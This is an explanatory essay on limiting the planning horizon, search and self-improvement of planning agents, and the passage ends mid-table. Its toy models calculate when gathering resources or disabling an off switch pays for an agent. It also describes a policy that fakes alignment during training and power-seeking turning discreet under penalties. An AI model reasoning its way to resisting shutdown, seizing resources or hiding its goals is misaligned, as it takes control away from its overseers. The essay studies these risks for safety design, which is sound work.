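# Limiting how far ahead planning agents look, what they optimise for and how much they improve themselves

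## How a planning agent works and which parts of it can be limited

A planning agent is a program that predicts where different courses of action would lead and then takes the one with the best predicted result. Chess engines work this way, and so do many machine controllers. *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) mentions their use in chemical and nuclear plants, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. The designer specifies what counts as a good result, and the agent works out how to achieve it. This is convenient, but the best-scoring plan may be one that the designer would have ruled out had they thought of it.

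AI safety researchers worry most about plans in which a very capable agent collects resources or keeps people from switching it off, because both would help with almost any task. One response is to leave the task as it is and limit the planning. An engineer can limit how many steps the agent simulates, how far in the future a reward can be and still count, how hard the agent searches, and how long it runs. The engineer can also decide whether the agent may change itself or build other agents. A tight limit on one of these often leaves the others unrestricted, so it helps to distinguish them from the start.

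### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn how to act from rewards. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes an agent that interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the environment is in some **state**, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an **action**, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a **reward**, a number that measures how well that step went. A **policy** is the rule that picks an action in each state. The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

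A policy can map each state directly to an action, without planning. A planning agent also has a world model and a planner. The **world model**, or simulator, predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an action. In chess, the rules are a perfect world model, but a robot usually has only an approximate one, which engineers write by hand or the robot learns from experience. The **planner** uses the world model to compare possible courses of action.

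### One pass through the planning loop

For example, a warehouse robot with a low battery can either work or charge. Working now earns a reward of 4 and leaves the battery almost empty. The robot can then do one more small job, worth 1, but it can no longer reach the charger, so after that job it is stranded and earns nothing more. Charging earns 0 and fills the battery. Working on a full battery earns 6 and drains it to low.

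At every step, the robot goes through the same loop:

1. It observes the current state: battery low.
2. It runs the world model forward from that state for each possible sequence of actions, down to a set number of steps. That number is the **search depth**.
3. It scores each sequence by adding up the predicted rewards, with later rewards counting for less.
4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, and only the first.
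5. It observes the new state and plans again.

The weight on later rewards comes from the **discount factor**, a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ, by which the planner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. At a search depth of two steps the robot has four plans to compare:

| Plan | Reward now | Reward next step | Score at γ = 0.9 | Score at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, then work | 4 | 1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
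| Work, then charge | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Charge, then work | 0 | 6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Charge, then charge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ at 0.9, the robot charges. If it searches only one step ahead, it compares 4 for working with 0 for charging, so it goes to work and is soon stranded.

Real planners rarely stop there with nothing in hand. At the point where simulation ends they add a **leaf value**, an estimate of all the reward still to come from that state. (The name comes from drawing the plans as a branching tree, whose tips are the leaves.) For a search depth of *d* steps the full score of a plan is

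r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵈ⁻¹rd₋₁ + γᵈV,

where the r's are the simulated rewards and V is the leaf value. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, use this formula in MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind.

Leaf values matter a great deal for anyone who wants to limit an agent, as the robot example shows. From a full battery, the robot can alternate between working and charging for ever, earning 6, 0, 6, 0 and so on, which adds up to about 31.6 at γ = 0.9. From an almost empty battery, it can earn 1 more. If a planner that simulates a single step uses these two numbers as leaf values, charging scores 0.9 × 31.6, or 28.4, and working scores 4.9, so the robot charges again. Although the planner searches only one step ahead, its choice depends on rewards over an unlimited future, because the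 leaf value includes them.

Planners use leaf values because searching deeper takes much more computation. Murphy gives the computation needed to examine every possibility as the product of the number of states and the number of actions, raised to the power of the depth. With three states and two actions, there are about 60 million paths at depth ten if any action might lead to any state. Most planners therefore examine only a sample of paths. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the best-known game programs, simulates many continuations and sends more of them down the branches that have scored well so far. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, a neural network reduces the number of branches searched by suggesting promising moves, and limits the depth needed by estimating the outcome at the leaves.

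### How far off a reward can lie and still count

Discounting gives an agent a rough horizon. Murphy points out that discounting by a factor of γ is like having a 1 − γ chance that everything ends at each step, so the agent plans as if it had about 1/(1 − γ) steps left, which is its **effective horizon**. This is 2 steps at γ = 0.5 and 10 steps at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.95 it is 20 steps, or two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent completely **myopic**. Writers on AI safety also use the word more loosely, for agents optimised for near-term reward.

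The last column of the robot's table shows the effect of a shorter horizon. At γ = 0.5, working scores higher than charging, and more depth does not change this. Even if the planner simulated every later step, working would still score 4.5 and charging about 4.1. The robot can foresee the empty battery, but it discounts that loss too heavily to choose charging.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, though, because discounting reduces their weight gradually. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its size, and one fifty steps away for half a percent. A large enough reward can outweigh any discount short of total. An engineer can set a hard cutoff in two ways. With a **fixed end date**, no reward after a set time counts, so the stretch of future that matters to the agent shrinks as the date approaches. With a **rolling window**, the agent always counts the next N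 steps, so the cutoff moves forward with the agent, which never reaches it. Planners that re-plan after every action usually have a rolling window unless someone deliberately designs them otherwise.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Planning Horizon*, describes a case between planning for a fixed number of steps and planning for ever. An agent travelling somewhere may not know how many steps the trip will take, but it does not consider what happens after it arrives. Its horizon is finite but not known in advance. Many everyday tasks for software agents have this kind of horizon, and "until the job is done" is a weaker limit than it sounds when the agent's own choices determine how long the job takes.

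### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

When people say that an agent "thinks long-term" or "only looks a few steps ahead", they may be referring to any of at least five different quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Search depth | Steps simulated before the planner stops and evaluates | A depth limit in the planner's code |
| Optimisation horizon | How far in the future a reward can lie and still influence the present choice | Discount factor, end date or window, and whatever the leaf values include |
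| Search strength | How many candidate plans the planner compares, and how strictly it takes only the best | Number of simulations, time per decision, randomness in the final choice |
| Length of the run | How long the agent goes on acting | A step budget, a timer, a person with an off switch |
| Self-improvement rounds | How often a changed version of the agent, or a new agent that it has built, takes over | Permissions, and the procedure for accepting new versions |

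**Search depth** can be close to zero even when the optimisation horizon covers a whole game. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on ten million chess games, with each possible move labelled by the engine Stockfish with an estimated chance of winning. To play, their program uses the network to estimate that chance for every legal move and picks the highest, without searching a tree of later moves. The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which the team calls grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because the same program rated only 2299 in a tournament against other engines and nobody has tested such networks in slow games. In the same tournament, search raised the rating of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero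 from 2418, using its value network alone, to 2858, with up to 400 simulations per move. Both versions play for the result at the end of the game, so removing search weakened the engine without shortening its optimisation horizon.

An agent that runs for years can have a short **optimisation horizon**. Model-predictive control, which is used in industrial plants and vehicles, optimises the predicted cost over a short window, applies the first part of the plan, measures the new state and starts again. In Howell and colleagues' simulated robots, each round of planning takes between 1 and 20 milliseconds. They say the method's core limitation is that it "cannot see past the fixed horizon", but report that such controllers can often solve tasks that take much longer than the window, depending on the task. A series of short-sighted choices can look far-sighted, so an observer who sees only the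 behaviour could easily misjudge the agent's horizon.

MuZero playing Atari video games combines weak **search strength** with a long horizon. Schrittwieser and colleagues set γ at 0.997, an effective horizon of about 333 steps, and allowed 50 simulations per move, compared with 800 in board games. In *Ms. Pac-Man* the program learned to play well even with 6 simulations per move during training, fewer than the 8 actions it had to choose from. They trained the world model to predict just five steps ahead, and that did not shorten the horizon either. Search strength is also easy to increase after training. In Go, MuZero kept playing better when given a hundred times as much search time per move as in training. In Atari the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations, perhaps because its world model was less accurate there.

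The **length of the run** can be a single decision, however much search goes into it. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to label their chess positions. It searched each move for 50 milliseconds with no limit on depth, and the run ended when it returned one number. All the labels together took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing, but Stockfish did not pursue any goal from one day to the next.

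The number of **self-improvement rounds** is zero for a controller whose code and settings stay fixed, however long it runs. By contrast, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that is built to rewrite itself. It starts with one coding agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from its growing archive. This agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test that uses real programming problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. Each task was a separate, bounded job, and the starting agent had no search tree. The underlying language model and the procedure for picking which agents to modify stayed the same throughout.

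An agent's **successors are** the changed versions of it and the new agents it builds. They can appear during a run. For example, the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a software agent that alters its own tools while working on a task. A training process can also produce successors without any agent editing code. MuZero's training used search to improve the network and used the improved network to guide the next searches. It produced a new version of the network every thousand training steps, for a million steps.

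### Planning in code and planning in a network

All of the caps on search require an agent that runs a search. Chess engines and model-predictive controllers clearly do. Their search is a loop that somebody wrote, with depth as a variable, so an engineer can read the depth, change it and log every plan that the program considered.

A trained network has no such variable. Murphy distinguishes planning at decision time from background planning, in which the simulation happens earlier. Agents in the Dreamer family, for instance, train their policy on imaginary experience generated by a learned world model, and the finished policy acts without simulating anything. Its weights already reflect the earlier planning, so a depth limit imposed at that stage would have no effect. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that by the end of training, MuZero played Atari well using only the network's first suggestion,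 with no further search. They take this to suggest that the network had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". Such a network may have learned only which actions tend to work, or it may run some kind of look-ahead internally. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence of look-ahead in Leela's networks.

Agents built on language models fall mostly on the learned side. In the simplest version, a program gives the model a task and the results so far, the model writes the next command, the program executes it, and the cycle repeats. The starting agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine works this way, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Murphy notes that in language models the policy and the world model are the same model. A chess engine has separate code for its planner and its simulator, but in a language model both are in one set of weights, if they exist at all.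 Before acting, the model may write out a plan that people can read, but no code sets how many steps the plan covers or which alternatives the model evaluates.

Some developers wrap a language model in explicit search, using a program that prompts the model for many candidate steps, scores them and continues from the best. A depth limit then limits the outer search but not any planning inside the model. Without explicit search, developers can still control the rewards used in training, the number of answers to sample and choose from, the length of the run, and whether the agent is allowed to change itself.

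### The basic case for limits

The robot's trip to the charger earned no reward and was worth making only because a full battery helps with later work. Charging is an **instrumental goal**, which is a goal an agent pursues because it helps with other goals. Charging a battery is harmless, but the same reasoning applies to gaining money, computing power, or influence over the people in charge. It also applies to avoiding being switched off, since an agent that has stopped collects no more reward.

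*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a hypothetical, very capable agent whose reward is the number of paperclips it produces. Such an agent might find that threatening people is an effective way to get their help, and that threats work better once nobody can reach the stop button. The reward counts only paperclips, so people and the button enter the plan only as means to produce more of them.

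The other worry is **runaway optimisation**, in which an agent's gains in power or ability lead to further gains faster than people can correct it. Holtman describes an agent that innovates so fast that its overseers cannot press the button in time. Here he measures power by the agent's ability to achieve its goals, whether through intelligence, resources or both. Self-improvement is the most obvious way this could happen. Zhang and colleagues had their system improve at coding because an agent that codes better should also be better at rewriting itself.

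Gathering resources, guarding the off switch and improving oneself all take effort now and bring a benefit later. Suppose that disabling a switch takes an agent one step of work and helps it only after fifty steps. If the agent counts only the next twenty steps, the plan scores worse than getting on with the job, because the score includes the extra work but not the benefit. This makes limits on the horizon attractive compared with rules against particular acts, because designers don't have to list off switches among the forbidden things or foresee which resource the agent might go after.

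Holtman builds an agent on this idea. It acts for ever but plans only N steps ahead, so it will "never put into motion any long term plans" to gain capabilities that would be useful only after more than N steps. He also expects overseers to have less to work out when predicting what the agent will do, and mistakes in the reward function about the far future to have no immediate effect on safety. He adds that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, describes an extreme version, an agent that considers only how best to answer the current question and so might have no instrumental incentives at all.

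The hope is that an agent that does not count distant rewards has no reason to prepare for them. How short the horizon has to be depends on how soon gaining power starts to increase the agent's reward, which varies by task.

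## At what horizon gaining power starts to pay

A simple model puts a number on this. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step by getting on with its task. Alternatively, it can spend its first *d* steps gathering resources, which earns nothing, and then earn *g* at every step, where *g* is greater than 1. The resources could be money, computing power or access to more machines. If the agent counts the next *H* steps equally and ignores everything after them, direct work earns *H* and the detour earns *g*(*H* − *d*). The detour wins when

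H > gd/(g − 1).

With *d* = 5 and *g* = 2, the break-even point is 10 steps. At a horizon of 9 steps, direct work earns 9 and the detour earns 8. At 11 steps, direct work earns 11 and the detour earns 12.

For an agent that discounts rewards over an unlimited future, direct work is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the detour is worth γᵈg/(1 − γ). The detour is worth more when γᵈg is greater than 1, which here means a discount factor γ above 0.871. That threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of only 7.7 steps, compared with 10 steps under a hard cutoff, because the small weights on later rewards add up. If an engineer sets γ to 0.9 to get an effective horizon of about ten steps, the detour is already worth more than direct work.

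*H* is the optimisation horizon, so it includes whatever the leaf values cover, however shallow the search.

### What moves the break-even point

| Case | g | d | Break-even horizon | Break-even γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2 | 5 | 10 steps | 0.871 |
| Resources help only slightly | 1.1 | 5 | 55 steps | 0.981 |
| Resources help a great deal | 10 | 5 | 5.6 steps | 0.631 |
| The agent gathers them faster | 2 | 1 | 2 steps | 0.5 |
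| Three of the five steps are already done | 2 | 2 | 4 steps | 0.707 |

A more capable agent makes better use of resources (larger *g*) and needs less time to get them (smaller *d*). Both changes shorten the safe horizon, so a limit that was safe for one version of an agent may be too long for the next. The last row describes an agent whose operators have already done part of the work of gaining power for it, for instance by giving it a payment account, administrator passwords and a rented cluster of computers. However large *g* becomes, the break-even horizon never falls below *d*, because the agent must finish the detour before it can benefit. For a very capable agent, it is therefore much more important to estimate how quickly it could gain power than how much the power would help.

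The risk of failure, by contrast, raises the break-even horizon. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and failure means that people shut the agent down permanently, then *pg* replaces *g* in the formula. With *g* = 2 and an 80% chance of success, the break-even horizon rises from 10 steps to 13.3. At a 50% chance, the detour isn't worthwhile at any horizon. Good monitoring can therefore partly substitute for a short horizon by making failure more likely.

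Resisting shutdown also has a break-even horizon. Suppose people will switch the agent off after *s* steps, but it can prevent this by first spending *d* steps disabling the switch. Over a horizon of *H* steps, it earns *s* if it complies and *H* − *d* if it resists, so resisting earns more when *H* is greater than *s* + *d*. If the shutdown is 50 steps away and disabling the switch takes one step, the horizon must be longer than 51 steps for resisting to earn more. If the shutdown is two steps away, the horizon only has to be longer than three. A horizon short enough to make the agent accept a scheduled shutdown may therefore be far too long for an emergency stop, which comes at short notice.

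When an agent plans towards a fixed end date, its remaining horizon eventually drops below the break-even point, and a detour to gain power is no longer worthwhile. A rolling window never shrinks, so the agent faces the same choice at every step.

Some detours are very long. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that has its own goal and plans over a long horizon. It behaves as its trainers want during training so that they don't modify it, then pursues its own goal afterwards. Here *d* is the remaining training time, and a policy gains nothing by pretending if its horizon ends before training does.

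The formula assumes that resources help the agent achieve its goal (*g* > 1). Researchers call the idea that resources help with most goals **instrumental convergence**, and several have tried to prove it.

### The theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they draw a reward function at random, work out the most reward that an agent could collect from *s* onwards, and average this over many draws:

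POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest total reward the agent can achieve, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in *s* already, which the agent cannot influence. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

The main example is a tiny world in which an agent can go left, go right or shut down. The right side has two states, and the agent can stay in either forever. The left side also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them. Every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. Each state on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The left-hand state where the agent can stay has a power between 1/2 and 2/3, because when the other left-hand state has the higher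 reward, the agent can be there only every second step.

The proof that most goals favour going right works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes going left the best choice, exchanging the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes going right best. So each reward function that favours left has a match that favours right, and the extra option on the right adds more that favour right. "Most" here means at least half of the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues point out that some of these assignments may be more likely than others in practice.

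At such a fork, going right is optimal for more reward functions than going left at every γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent compares only the next two states, so neither side has an advantage if all rewards come from the same distribution. Going right takes no longer than going left, so *d* and the break-even horizon are both 0. A short horizon gives an agent a reason to turn down power that takes time to acquire, but not power it can gain by choosing one of two equally quick routes.

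The shutdown result applies only at γ = 1, where the agent cares about its average reward over an endless future. Such an agent looks for the best lasting situation it can reach, and being switched off is only one of many. In Pac-Man, a player who avoids the ghosts can still reach thousands of lasting situations, while being caught leaves only one. For most reward functions, the best of those thousands gives more reward than being caught, so the optimal policy is to stay alive. It is a conjecture in the paper that agents with γ close to 1 would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

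Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents don't always seek power. In one of their examples, heading north keeps three end states in reach and has a power of 3/4, while heading north-east keeps two of the three and has a power of 2/3. Yet north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, the best end state is one of the two that both routes can reach, and going north is a detour. The theorems also assume optimal policies in small, fully visible worlds, whereas trained agents are rarely optimal and seldom see their whole environment. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the results from optimal policies to a wide range of other decision-making procedures and proves that the tendency to seek power gets stronger as more power is at stake.

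An older result deals with resources directly. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published it in 2015, and Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets it out in detail. Their model divides the universe into regions. An agent moves resources between regions and adds up its utility over a finite number of steps, without discounting. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that returns at least the resources put in and sometimes more. There are three theorems:

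- If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, adding a cheap lunch there to an optimal strategy leaves the strategy optimal.
- If the extra resources would increase its utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region.
- If the agent does care about the region, but by at most an amount *c*, the same holds whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than *c*.

In the illustration, each region is a row of bits, and the agent values 1s, with a different weight for each region. Scrambling a 1 releases a unit of energy, which can turn a 0 into a 1 in any region. The agent therefore scrambles the bits in the regions it values least and writes 1s in the regions it values most. Nothing in the illustration slows this transfer, so the fate of the least valued regions depends on the weight the agent gives them, and shortening the horizon would hardly protect them.

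### The objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these results fall well short of showing that AI will take power from people. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that are often all called instrumental convergence. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for an AI catastrophe needs the strongest claim, and in his view no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes it.

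Thorstad has three objections to Turner and colleagues. Their theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about disempowering people. The step from one to the other is only a conjecture, and it isn't an obvious one. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds a tendency to preserve options but argues that disempowering people might close some off, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

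In his second objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this works and the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would realise that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number too.

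The third objection is that an agent acts on its actual rewards, not on rearrangements of them. Most rearrangements of its values would favour resisting shutdown, but this matters only if training could easily have produced one of them. For example, there are many bad things one could do to an old lady, but Thorstad could not easily have turned out to value robbing her over helping her across the street.

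Thorstad makes a related objection to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. He argues that somebody has to set the weights on the regions, and designers could give a large weight to the region with people in it, which would lead the agent to move resources towards people. He also argues that such models describe an agent intelligent enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against doing so.

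The Dreamland argument seems right that the number of reward functions favouring an action is not the probability that a trained agent will take it, so these theorems don't give a failure rate. But an engineer assessing a particular agent doesn't need to count reward functions. If the agent's reward doesn't depend on what happens to people, and resources would increase that reward, the break-even formula applies to it whatever rewards other agents have. Thorstad concedes this when he calls it plausible, though "not especially novel", that agents indifferent to humanity would treat it badly.

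He answers that capable agents probably won't be indifferent. When he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do halfway through a task with real tools. Some evidence also points the other way. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 finding that language models fine-tuned to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. The same paper warns that penalising power-seeking when people notice it could reward more discreet forms.

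Thorstad's standard of proof also suits his question, whether agents would permanently disempower humanity, better than it suits the choice of a horizon limit. Someone setting a horizon wants to prevent much smaller problems, such as an agent quietly renting extra servers or delaying its own shutdown, and the second of Thorstad's three claims is enough for those.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a view between the two sides. He models choices as finite decision trees and counts one position as more powerful than another if the agent can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes from it. When one position offers everything the other does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. When it improves on the other in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost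 certain to choose it and will accept a small risk to reach it.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. In one of his examples, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten possible outcomes, an agent that values nine of them at 1 and the tenth at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the tenth, but 11/12 from making one of the nine more likely. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 gets 1/4 from making that outcome more likely, but 1/9 from ruling out one of the others. We therefore can't tell which ability gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

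The exception is an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects this to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects or the downsides are very large. In a world with many strong competitors, where grabbing power is risky and closes off other options, convergence is much less useful for predicting what agents will do. In the break-even formula, near-absolute power means a very large *g*, which shrinks the safe horizon towards *d*. The theoretical case for expecting power-seeking is therefore strongest for the agents that would need the shortest horizons.

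### Whether shorter is safer

All of this suggests that the horizon should be as short as the task allows if power-seeking is the only concern, but a short horizon creates other dangers.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards, in runs that end when the budget reaches zero. The agent can't lose more than it has, so it ignores any loss beyond that, much as the shareholders of a bankrupt company don't have to pay its remaining debts.

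In one of their examples, an AI assistant earns points for satisfying a user, who leaves if the total falls to zero. The assistant has 10 points and one round left to play:

| Reply | Possible results | True average | Average as the agent counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

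The agent counts both −20 and −100 as −10, because 10 points is all it has to lose. It therefore picks the very detailed answer, the only one that could end in disaster for the user. With many rounds left and a low budget, the same agent asks for more detail and builds up trust slowly, since it would lose all later rewards if it lost the user. When Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared horizons numerically, the optimal policy stopped choosing the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. With a large enough budget, the effect disappears and the agent takes the action with the best true average.

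The paper also tests language models on a version of the problem. The player starts with one dollar and chooses a coin in each round. A silver coin always pays one dollar, and a gold coin wins or loses ten dollars with equal probability. Going broke ends the game. Over three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver. Over ten rounds silver is better: taking it every time ends at $11, while one gold flip followed by silver averages $10. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver in both games, and so did the reasoning models in the short game when told to answer quickly. The test was informal and covered only one game and a few 2025 models, but it suggests that better reasoning makes the problem worse,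 because an agent has to work out that it can escape the losses before it can exploit this.

Raising the penalty for the disaster doesn't help, because the agent can't lose more than its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer has to reward alternatives that cannot lead to the disaster, which is possible only if such alternatives exist. They also consider lengthening the horizon until the agent chooses the safer action. But the long-horizon agent is careful because it has an incentive to stay in operation, which a short horizon was supposed to remove. Lengthening the horizon therefore also gives the agent more reason to avoid being switched off.

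Damage that falls after the horizon causes the same problem even without a budget. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra 3 now and does damage worth 100 twenty steps later. An agent with a ten-step cutoff takes the shortcut because it doesn't count the damage. It refuses only if the cutoff is at least twenty steps, but the resource-gathering detour from the start of this section breaks even at ten, so no hard cutoff prevents both the shortcut and the detour.

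Discounting does a little better in this case. The agent refuses the shortcut when 100γ²⁰ is greater than 3, which requires γ above 0.839, and it refuses the detour when γ is below 0.871. Any γ between these limits prevents both, because a large loss still counts for something when it is far away. The range is narrow, though, and it disappears for a more capable agent with *g* = 3, because the upper limit drops to 0.803. It also disappears if the damage is 10 instead of 100, because the lower limit rises to 0.942.

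A horizon of *N* steps also fails to prevent harmful acts that serve the agent's goal within *N* steps. How much an agent can do in that time depends on its speed and its access to the world, and a very capable one might do serious damage in hours. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system looks for a cure for cancer and within weeks has given every living person tumours so that it can run its trials faster. The system doesn't need to accumulate power for later or care what happens after the cure. A deadline would make things worse by giving it more reason to choose the fastest method.

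## Choosing the depth and horizon of an explicit planner

An engineer can set the horizon of an explicit planner to an exact number of steps, but must also choose where to count from. A twenty-step horizon can be measured from the start of the run or from the agent's current step, and the agent has different reasons to gather resources in each case. Leaf values can also undo the limit if they include estimates of rewards beyond it, and errors in the world model affect how far ahead it is worth planning.

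### Three ways to cut off the future

Suppose the agent is at step k of its run, and r(t) is the reward at step t.

| Limit | What the agent maximises at step k | What happens as the run goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date m | r(k) + r(k+1) + … + r(m) | The cutoff stays at m, so fewer and fewer steps count |
| Rolling window of N steps | r(k) + r(k+1) + … + r(k+N−1) | The cutoff moves forward with the agent |
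| Discounting | r(k) + γr(k+1) + γ²r(k+2) + … | There is no cutoff, and weights fade at the same rate from every starting point |

An example in *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows how much the form of the limit matters. An agent can collect a reward once, at any step it chooses. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on towards 1. With a rolling window of two steps, the agent compares the current reward with the next one, which is always larger, so it waits for ever and earns nothing. With discounting at γ = 0.9, it takes 3/4 at the third step, because 4/5 one step later would be worth only 0.72. With a fixed end date at step 10, it waits until then and takes 10/11.

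The agent with the rolling window is **time-inconsistent**, meaning that it abandons its own plan although nothing unexpected has happened. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent avoids this in every environment only if the relative weights of future rewards never change as time passes. A fixed end date meets this condition because a reward before step m always has weight 1 and a reward after it always has weight 0. So does discounting, because a reward one step later always counts γ times as much. A two-step window violates the condition because the agent ignores a reward at step 3 when it is at step 1, but gives that reward full weight at step 2. Among rules that depend only on the length of the delay, discounting is the only consistent one, a result that goes back to Strotz in 1955.

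This matters to anyone who supervises an agent by reading its plans. At the first step, the two-step planner's log shows a plan to collect its reward. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes time inconsistency as bad planning in which the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions, and an overseer who trusts the log will wrongly anticipate them too.

Lattimore and Hutter add that game programs often search to a fixed depth and rarely have serious problems, presumably because few games reward delay in this way. Gathering money or computing power often does reward delay.

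A fixed end date is hard to choose in practice. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that people usually don't know an agent's lifetime in advance, because how long they let it run depends on how good its output is. The end date still has to be a fixed number in the planner's objective, because if it were defined as the moment when people switch the agent off, the agent could lengthen its horizon by delaying that moment. Stopping the run at a set time, as one of Holtman's interlocks does, isn't enough either, because a planner that doesn't take the stop into account still counts the rewards after it.

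Time consistency also doesn't show that an agent is safe. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes weights on future rewards that shrink roughly as the inverse square of the step number. An agent that uses them sticks to its plans, but its horizon grows with its age: at step 1,000, half of the remaining weight lies beyond the next 1,000 steps. Hutter finds this attractive because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance. But it also means that a horizon that was safe in testing will become too long during use.

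### The short-time-horizon agent

Holtman's **short-time-horizon agent** is a pure rolling-window planner. At every step, it builds a new simulated "planning world" from its present state, its learned world model and its reward function. This world stops after N steps, whereas an ordinary planner's continues without end. The agent works out the best policy for the simulated world and takes the action that this policy recommends for the present state. Holtman calls the design counterfactual because the simulation is deliberately inaccurate, since the real world and the agent both continue after step N. The score is the sum of the rewards inside the simulation, so there are no leaf values.

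Each of the three advantages he claims for the design holds with a qualification.

- **Overseers have less to foresee.** This is true of each plan taken alone. A series of investments that each pay off within N steps can still add up to a large gain in power that no single plan contained.
- **Mistakes in the reward about the far future do no immediate harm.** They take effect when the window reaches the events in question. People have time to correct them, but the mistakes don't go away if nobody does.
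- **People could exploit the agent's short-sightedness.** They could, for example, offer it something that helps for N steps and harms it afterwards. Thieves and competitors could do the same.

The design also makes the agent less capable. Hutter notes that every horizon is too short for some task; five moves, for example, are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

### How leaf values bring back a long horizon

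Most working planners do add leaf values, and these can undo the limit entirely, as they did for the warehouse robot.

Suppose the earlier detour, where five unpaid steps of gathering resources raise earnings from 1 to 2 per step, is part of a 20-step run. The planner searches one step ahead and adds a leaf value equal to the most it can earn in the remaining 19 steps.

| First step | Reward now | Leaf value | Score with leaf value | Score without |
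|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 28 | 29 | 1 |
| Start gathering | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

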